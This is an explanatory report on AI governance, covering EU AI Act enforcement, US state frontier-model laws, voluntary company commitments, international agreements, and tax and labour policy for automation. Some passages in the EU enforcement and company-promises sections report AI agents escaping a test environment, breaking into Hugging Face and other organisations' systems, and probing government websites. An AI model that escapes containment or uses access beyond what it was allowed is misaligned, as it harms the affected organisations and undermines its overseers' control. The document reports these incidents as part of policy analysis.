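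The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. The first covered safety, security, outside testing, and how providers monitor models after release. For the second, the AI Office held informal talks first, then sent formal requests to more than 30 companies that had neither joined those talks nor published a summary of their training content.

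Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, describes the supervision before August as very cooperative. He is a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, so he saw the process directly but also has an interest in pleasing his clients. The AI Office's letters had the mild title "Simple request for information". If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can test a model itself, under procedures the Commission adopted on 20 July, according to Sorainen's *European Legal Update* (2026).

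The first serious test came from accidents. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic then reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three cases where its models had entered other organisations' systems. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that the Commission found the companies' voluntary statements inadequate and asked both for more information.

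On 11 September a Commission spokesman went further and said it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall publicly in connection with particular incidents.

It is unclear whether the Act covers these incidents. It generally exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, and specialists quoted by Hardwareluxx doubt that it applies. A Commission official argued that it could apply if a model escaped from a test and affected the EU market. This gap could matter if AI companies use their most capable models internally for months before selling them, for example to speed up their own research. The Commission had not found a breach or imposed a penalty when Hardwareluxx reported the dispute.

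cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, suggested that companies' warnings about their own products might be partly marketing. But she also said that companies should not put a system on the market if they consider it very dangerous.

The AI Office may also be too small for the work. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain recommending that the office have at least 160 staff supervising general-purpose models by 2030. A threat to test or recall a model is not very credible if the regulator lacks the staff to examine it.

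#### Rules that waited for standards

Relying on soft rules for detail can also delay the law. The AI Act has separate duties for "high-risk" uses, such as those in education, biometrics and hiring. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but the EU postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028, according to Axios' *Europe's AI Act gets real* (2026). Lawfare reports that the Commission originally proposed tying the delay to whether technical standards and the bodies that check compliance were ready. Companies did not yet have an agreed way to meet duties that were already law.

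A much narrower rule came sooner, on 2 December 2026, when the EU banned AI systems that create sexual images of people without their consent. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. Legislators could define this harm without waiting for a technical standard, but it is much harder to specify how accurate and fair a hiring system must be.

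### American state laws and the White House Accord

The United States has no comparable federal statute, so the binding rules for advanced models come from the states. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has applied since January 2026. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

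New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach and comes into force on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois's Senate Bill 315 also uses a revenue trigger and adds audits. An audit can reveal whether a company follows its published plan, which outsiders can rarely tell from the plan alone.

President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that the accord provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. Trump called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it.

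| Instrument | Trigger | Main duty | Enforcer | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, all general-purpose models | Wide range of tasks | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training content | European Commission | Duties August 2025, enforcement August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10^25 operations or designation | Testing, risk reduction, incident reports, security | European Commission | Same dates |
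| EU code of practice | Company signs | Follow the code's measures | European Commission, through the Act | July 2025 |
| California | 10^26 operations; more duties above $500 million revenue | Publish safety plans, report serious incidents | State attorney general | January 2026 |
| New York | 10^26 operations and revenue above $500 million | Publish safety plans, report serious incidents | State attorney general, with a new state office | January 2027 |
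| White House Accord | Company signs | Internal controls, external auditor, board committee | None in law | September 2026 |

Companies can choose whether to sign the Accord and the EU's code, but refusing has different consequences. A company that doesn't sign the code still has to obey the AI Act. One that doesn't sign the Accord, or signs it and then ignores it, risks only damage to its reputation and the government's displeasure. That displeasure could matter considerably to a company that wants public contracts.

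It is too early to tell whether the Accord will lead to a law or forestall one. Its audits could help legislators if the auditors publish their findings, because a law could then require the checks that proved useful. If the findings stay private, the Accord may mostly give opponents of legislation an argument, as private boiler inspection did in Britain. However, Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) had reported earlier that month that OpenAI, one of the signatories, supported a law.

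### Company promises under competition

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause the development of more capable models if its safeguards fell behind, but it dropped this promise in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that under its new policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over competitors. Anthropic reasoned that if it stopped alone, less careful developers would carry on and set the pace.

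This reasoning is plausible, but it also describes the situation in which a pause would have hurt Anthropic the most. The original promise was fairly precise and came from a company that took safety seriously, but it lacked delegation, because Anthropic itself decided what the promise required and could rewrite it.

A simple example shows when a promise can survive competition. Suppose two companies are deciding whether to pause, and each measures the result against what happens if both carry on:

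| | The rival pauses | The rival carries on |
|---|---|---|
| **The company pauses** | Gains $0.5 billion | Loses $2 billion |
| **The company carries on** | Gains $2 billion | No change |

Both would be better off if both paused, since the $0.5 billion includes the value of avoiding an accident. But each does better by carrying on, whatever the other does, so even a sincere agreement to pause is unstable unless the penalty for breaking it exceeds $1.5 billion. A fine of 3% of turnover exceeds that only for a company with a turnover above $50 billion, so the threat of losing a whole market through a recall could matter more than the fine.

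If a company gained only $0.2 billion by carrying on alone, however, it would prefer to pause as long as it trusted its rival to do the same. Verification would then be enough, without any penalty. Voluntary commitments are most useful in this second situation, and outside evaluators can provide the verification.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a proposal of this kind in September 2026. He called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, for companies to coordinate the pace of progress, and for governments to cooperate. Anthropic committed to the first step, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would match it, as ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry did not need to slow down.

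Embedded evaluators would improve on a company's own reports, because they could see unreleased models and failed tests. But they would need the right to tell a regulator or the public what they saw, and some protection from removal if the company disliked their conclusions. A pledge to host evaluators is also easier to keep than a promise to pause, since hosting them costs a company much less than stopping work.

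Companies can still pause training despite competition. OpenAI paused training of its latest models in September after its agents had probed American government websites, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026). Continuing after such a failure would also have harmed the company. A company may therefore pause after a visible accident but not for a risk that has not yet caused one, even though advance promises are supposed to cover such risks.

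### Agreements between countries

Shaffer and Pollack argue that governments also use soft international law to counter hard law, and vice versa, contrary to the common view that the two either replace or support each other. A country that dislikes a treaty can promote a rival set of principles, and one that dislikes the principles can take the dispute to a body with stronger powers. Their main example is the conflict between the United States and the EU over genetically modified food.

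They expect soft and hard law to support each other when powerful states agree, and to conflict when those states disagree about who should gain. When the two conflict, soft law can lose its flexibility, because negotiators start to treat every phrase as if a court might enforce it. Hard law becomes less certain as competing texts blur its meaning.

The same could happen with AI. American companies might argue that an audit under the White House Accord should count as compliance with the EU's code. This would save everyone work if the audit were as demanding as the code, but if it were weaker, the Accord would undermine the EU's rules without any change to the AI Act.

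The most important soft arrangement between rivals is the one between the United States and China. Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the two governments agreed in September 2026 to hold regular talks and set up a channel for AI incidents. China calls the talks simply an AI dialogue. The channel could stop either country from mistaking an escaped AI agent for a deliberate attack, though it does not restrict either country's models. Both can want such a channel without trusting each other, like the companies in the second situation above.

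Wider agreements are mostly statements of principle or technical standards. UNESCO and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development have issued principles, and the international standards bodies ISO and IEEE have written standards on subjects such as trustworthiness and machine learning. Wallach and colleagues point out that similar documents can hide real differences, such as the use of "harmony" in the Beijing AI Principles where others refer to human rights. They also complain that companies dominate standards writing and that civil society has little part in it.

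They found no comprehensive international register of AI incidents either. A register would be a good first use of soft law, since governments could start one without agreeing on what to ban, and its records would help them decide later. But countries and companies would be tempted to leave out their most embarrassing cases, which are often the most useful. Binding national duties to report incidents, like those in the EU, would make a voluntary international register more complete.

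### What the triggers measure

None of these triggers measures whether AI is replacing human labour. The compute threshold comes closest to measuring a model's risk, but it does so indirectly and becomes less accurate over time. The EU wants its strictest duties to cover the most advanced models *at any given time*, but the threshold is fixed at 10^25 operations. If the computing power used to train the leading models grows fourfold a year, the ratio of the threshold to that computing power will fall to a sixty-fourth of its starting value in three years.

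The threshold can also miss dangerous models. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, a developer could match the capabilities of a model trained with 10^25 operations two years later using about 1.1 × 10^24, well below the threshold. The Act addresses both problems by letting the Commission amend the threshold and designate particular models, though the Commission must first identify those models.

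Revenue partly indicates a company's economic importance, but the revenue threshold in the state laws mainly spares small developers, and $500 million is tiny compared with an economy. A company could also pass that threshold by selling chatbots to people who use them for fun. A well-funded laboratory with a dangerous unreleased model might have hardly any revenue, so a revenue threshold alone would not cover it.

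The EU's criterion of 10,000 business users is the only one here that directly counts use by firms. But the EU has tens of millions of businesses, so 10,000 is well under 0.1% of them. A model with that many business users is a successful product, but it may not have changed how anyone works. The criterion also counts only who has access to a model, so a shop that uses it to draft the occasional email counts the same as a bank that has used it to automate its loan department.

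These triggers are reasonable for harms such as cyberattacks, which don't depend on wide use, but poorly suited to the deeper change Garfinkel describes. Software could take over most bookkeeping, customer service and legal drafting through many models that each fall below the compute threshold and pose no systemic risk on their own.

A trigger for that change would have to measure something else, such as the share of work that AI completes without human review, or labour's share of national income. It would also have to lead to different duties, because testing a bookkeeping model for its ability to design weapons would not help the bookkeepers it replaced.

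## Labour, tax and ownership policy

If AI replaced many workers, the damage would spread beyond the people who lost their jobs, because wages are the main source of tax revenue in rich countries. Payroll contributions also help fund social insurance, and workers get much of their bargaining power from the threat to stop work. If labour's share of national income fell, tax revenue, social insurance funding and workers' bargaining power would all weaken when more people needed help.

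### A public budget that depends on wages

In 2023, EU governments took 37.0% of employees' income in tax, including social contributions, but only 19.6% of capital income. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (Bastani, Graetz and colleagues, 2026) uses these rates to estimate how automation would affect public budgets. Employees received 51.9% of the value the economy produced. The table applies the same tax rates to an economy that produces €100.

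| | Today | Labour's share falls by 10 points | Labour's share falls to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour income | €51.9 | €41.9 | €10.0 |
| Capital income | €48.1 | €58.1 | €90.0 |
| Tax on labour | €19.2 | €15.5 | €3.7 |
| Tax on capital | €9.4 | €11.4 | €17.6 |
| Total revenue | €28.6 | €26.9 | €21.3 |

The loss is limited because capital income is also taxed. A ten-point fall in labour's share costs the government €1.7, or 6%, and even near-complete replacement of labour would cost about a quarter of this revenue. The economy would probably also be larger. If output grew by 12% alongside that ten-point fall, revenue would rise from €28.6 to €30.1, though it would still fall as a share of output.

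Automation's effect on the budget deficit depends on what people expect from public services. In the main scenario that Bastani and colleagues model, automation raises output by about 12%, and people want 11.3% more health care, education and other services. Providing them raises the deficit, as a share of output, by nearly one percentage point. Services could grow by only 7.3% without adding to the deficit. If the government froze them at today's level, the deficit would fall by 1.5 points.

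The model leaves out unemployment, so it may understate the problem. The result also depends on who owns the machines. If foreign investors supply the extra capital, the deficit rises even if services are frozen, because the owners spend their income abroad and may pay tax on it there.

A government could not make up for a collapse in wages by taxing them harder. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, derive the most that a tax on labour can raise:

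largest revenue as a share of output = w ÷ (1 + ε × w)

Here w is labour's share of output, and ε measures how strongly people reduce their work when the tax rises. If ε is 0.5, the limit is about 41% of output when labour's share is 52%, but only 9.5% when labour's share is 10%. Reaching the 9.5% limit would take a tax rate of 95%.

### Steering AI towards complementing workers

The gap between the two tax rates also gives employers a reason to automate. Suppose an employer pays €100 for a worker to do a job, including €37 in tax, and a machine could do it for €95, including €19 in tax. The employer saves €5 by choosing the machine, but the government loses €18. Before tax, the worker is cheaper, at €63 compared with €76 for the machine.

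Klinova, in *Governing AI to Advance Shared Prosperity*, argues that AI development concentrates on saving labour partly because of tax systems like this, and partly because the culture of AI research treats matching human performance as the main measure of success. Klinova wants governments and developers to steer AI towards uses that raise demand for workers. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, supports a similar proposal by Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, who call it "machine usefulness".

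The main difficulty is predicting which inventions will help workers, which nobody can do reliably. Self-driving technology can replace taxi drivers, but it can also take people to places too dangerous for a human driver. Companies can freely call almost any product "augmenting", and some makers of workplace surveillance software already advertise it as a way to help employees. Klinova would require developers to disclose their products' effects on labour, including results from independent worker surveys. These surveys would expose the worst surveillance tools but miss people who lost their jobs at a rival firm that could not compete.

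Steering also requires work that people do better than machines. Susskind (2021), in *Technological Unemployment*, points out that many economic models assume people will be better at any new tasks that technology creates. If machines are better at those tasks too, there is less human work for steering to support. Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz have argued that taxes on labour-replacing technology can encourage firms to develop kinds that are more helpful to workers, but that these taxes stop working once labour has lost most of its value. Steering is therefore a policy for the early years, while AI still resembles past general purpose technologies.

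### Bargaining power and employment law

AI can weaken workers without replacing them. An employer who cannot see how hard people work has to motivate them with good pay and conditions. Klinova argues that monitoring removes much of the reason to offer them. Amazon has used a system that tracks warehouse workers' productivity and can dismiss them automatically, according to Beraja and Yuchtman (2025), in *Generalized Disruption*.

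In 2026 California banned employers from letting AI alone decide to dismiss someone. New York City has required independent bias audits of automated hiring and promotion tools since July 2023. Laws like these protect people from an algorithm's mistakes, so they are useful however fast AI spreads, but they don't protect jobs. A ban on dismissals by AI alone would not stop a manager from replacing a whole department with software, because a person would have made that decision.

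### Taxing consumption, rents or compute

Korinek and Lockwood recommend different taxes for two stages. In the first, when AI has displaced much human labour but people still do most of the consuming, they would rely mainly on a consumption tax, because people pay it whether their money comes from wages or from shares. Unlike a tax on the ordinary return to capital, it does not discourage saving and investment.

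A consumption tax that replaced every other tax would add 37.5% to prices, because American governments collect about 25% of GDP in tax and consumption is about two-thirds of income. A flat rate would take a larger share of income from poor people, who spend most of what they earn. Korinek and Lockwood would offset this by paying everyone the same amount out of the revenue.

In Carvalho's example, a wealthy family that owns a car factory sells cars and spends the profits, and the government taxes it at several points. If the family converted the factory to make robots that grew its food and cleaned its house, it would buy and sell very little, leaving few transactions to tax. Few families own a factory, but Korinek and Lockwood also accept that untaxed production at home limits how far governments can rely on consumption taxes.

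A tax on computing hardware is mostly less suitable at this stage because it discourages investment in the equipment that produces the growth. Korinek and Lockwood prefer to tax AI services when consumers buy them. Businesses that use AI to make something else would be exempt, as they are from value-added tax. Nevada already has a somewhat similar tax, an excise on connecting passengers to driverless cars. *Position* (2026) calls for research on taxing tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process.

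Reason Foundation's *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer* argues that the case for taxing compute relies on overconfident predictions about decades of technological change. This objection is strong against a tax that starts now, but weaker against one that would start only if the predictions came true. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026) offers a possible condition for starting the tax. In its model, taxing AI becomes worthwhile when people in cognitive jobs start to consider manual ones.

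Taxes on economic rents are attractive at any stage. A rent is a return above what an investor needed to go ahead. If a company would have built a model for a 10% return and earns 40%, the government could in theory take the other 30 points without changing the company's decision. But an investor may have needed the chance of a 40% return to make up for several failures, and taking all 30 points would then discourage the next investment.

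Korinek and Lockwood's second stage is much more speculative. In it, AI systems produce most economic value and use up a growing share of it for purposes that never reach human consumers, so governments would have to tax AI capital directly. In the simplest version of the model, the best tax rate is about 4% a year, the rate at which people are usually assumed to discount the future. The result is useful mainly as a warning that a consumption tax cannot raise much revenue when people consume very little of the economy's output.

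### Owning a share of AI

A government can also collect part of AI's profits as a shareholder. Korinek and Lockwood discuss public investment funds, windfall clauses in which companies commit to share exceptional profits, and Universal Basic Capital, which would give everyone shares in AI companies. They regard all of these as insurance. The shares should pay more if AI replaces workers and wages fall. If AI stalls, the shares earn little, but people keep their wages.

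Replacing wages would take a very large fund. At a 4% return, an annual income of €20,000 requires €500,000 of assets per person. A fund that invested €10,000 for each citizen would pay €400 a year, or €4,000 if its shares rose tenfold. The government would also have to buy shares at prices that already reflect investors' hopes for AI. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarises a proposal by Jeremy Bearer-Friend and Sarah Polcz for equity taxes that would give the public a stake in generative AI companies. The government would not have to buy these shares, but the taxes would reduce what investors can expect to earn.

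AI also gives value to some things that nobody clearly owns, which Beraja and Yuchtman call contestable inputs. Before language models, it hardly mattered who had the right to train software on a newspaper's archive. Now *The New York Times* is suing OpenAI over this, and OpenAI argues that its use of public material is fair. Beraja and Yuchtman expect similar disputes over genetic data, low-altitude airspace for delivery drones, and pavement space for delivery robots. How courts and legislators settle these claims will partly determine who profits from AI.

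Klinova notes that people whose work trains an AI system almost never receive royalties or shares in it. Such payments might be fair, but they would not replace many wages. If AI companies paid $10 billion a year for data and a billion people shared the money equally, each would get $10 a year.

### Competition policy and political power

Competition among AI companies would help pass the savings from automation on to customers through lower prices. Carvalho also wants competition because he fears that a few companies could come to control much of the world's cognitive work and use that control to gain political power.

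Regulators usually look at a company's share of one market, which can miss control through layers of shareholdings. In Carvalho's example, someone buys 51% of a company worth $100 billion. That company buys 51% of ten companies worth $10 billion each, and each of those buys 51% of ten more worth $1 billion each. The first buyer now controls companies worth $300 billion but is entitled to only about 30% of their profits. Carvalho wants regulators to map such networks before they approve a merger. He expects fierce lobbying against this and accepts that stricter rules could hold back innovation.

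Competition would not solve the main problem Carvalho describes. Feudal lords needed peasants, and factory owners needed workers, so peasants and workers had some power to demand better treatment. If machines did the work, the rich would have less reason to support public schools, health care or a basic income. He concedes that this could happen even if AI were cheap and many companies sold it.

Carvalho presents this as an unlikely worst case, and the position of retired people is a good reason to doubt it. They receive large public pensions although no employer needs their work, because they vote. Democratic rights can therefore protect people without economic leverage, as long as those rights survive. He proposes strengthening democracy directly, for example by choosing some legislators by lot. He also wants democratic countries outside the United States to build their own AI systems,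 partly because they would find it hard to tax American companies. Building these systems would be an expensive way to protect a tax base, and they might not be good enough to compete.

Beraja and Yuchtman also expect economic and political disruption to interact, but they are less sure of the direction. AI could help a government find people who need support, or it could spread misinformation and make repression easier. They add that the economic case for helping workers displaced by generative AI is weaker than the case for helping displaced drivers, because workers displaced by generative AI earn more. The political pressure to help them may be stronger for the same reason, just as pressure to act was stronger when dangerous electric wires threatened New York's politicians.

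### Acting before knowing which view is right

*The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, compares three views of AI and work. The "alarmed" expect AI to replace much office work within about ten years. The "patient" expect the change to take several decades, and the "excited" expect AI to create more work than it removes.

Each group has some evidence. In one test of professional tasks that take people about seven hours, expert judges rated the work of GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, as equal to or better than a human professional's 83% of the time. But in a test of freelance projects that take several days, the best system that month matched a professional on only about 4%. Those who are excited can point to Finnish firms whose employment grew by 23% after they adopted automation, because they used it to make new products. But a shop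 that replaces four cashiers with four machines and one supervisor is just as ordinary, and it employs fewer people.

Tawil argues that some measures are reasonable under all of these views, so governments can act without choosing between them. The first is to collect better data. The Census Bureau's survey shows how many firms use AI but provides little information about how much work AI does in those firms. AI developers and payroll companies could help the government publish more detailed figures.

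The second is to test wage insurance and training on a small scale. Wage insurance pays people who lose a job and find another at lower pay. If it covered half the difference, someone whose pay fell from $60,000 to $45,000 would receive $7,500 a year. Research suggests it raised the long-term earnings of workers who had lost jobs to foreign trade. Retraining has a weaker record. The benefits of an important American programme faded, partly because the skills it taught became obsolete. Technical courses have worked better than courses in sales or services, but technical jobs are among the most exposed to AI.

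Both pilots are cheap and would help if either the patient or the excited are right. They would help much less if the alarmed are right, because they depend on people finding another job. A government preparing for that possibility also needs a way to pay people who cannot find work.

### Which measures to adopt now

The table sorts the measures by how much change they need to be worthwhile. The triggers are examples.

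| When to use it | Measures |
|---|---|
| Now, even if change is modest | Better data; pilots of wage insurance and training; limits on dismissal by AI; clearer rights over data; competition policy; better collection of consumption taxes; efforts to steer AI; a modest public investment fund |
| Pass now, start with a trigger | Longer unemployment support if job-finding rates collapse; a windfall tax if AI companies' returns pass a set level; a shift from wage taxes to consumption taxes if labour's share falls by five points |
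| Only if AI widely replaces labour | A basic income large enough to live on; public ownership on the scale needed to replace wages; direct taxes on AI capital |

A public investment fund and steering are in the first row because neither works well if it has to wait for a trigger. By the time labour's share of income has fallen, shares in AI companies may already be expensive and there may be little human work left to complement. Carvalho's argument is also a reason to pass the second-row measures early, while employers still need workers and workers can bargain for these measures.

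Tax triggers can be slow. Suppose the shift to consumption taxes starts when labour's share of income, averaged over three years to smooth out recessions, is five points below its old level. If the share falls by one point a year, the shift starts after six years. If it falls by five points a year, the shift starts after two years, when the share is ten points down. At the EU's tax rates, the government would then be losing revenue worth about 1.7% of output a year, which most governments could cover by borrowing for a while. People who lose their jobs usually can't borrow against wages that may never return, so the trigger for unemployment support should use monthly data.
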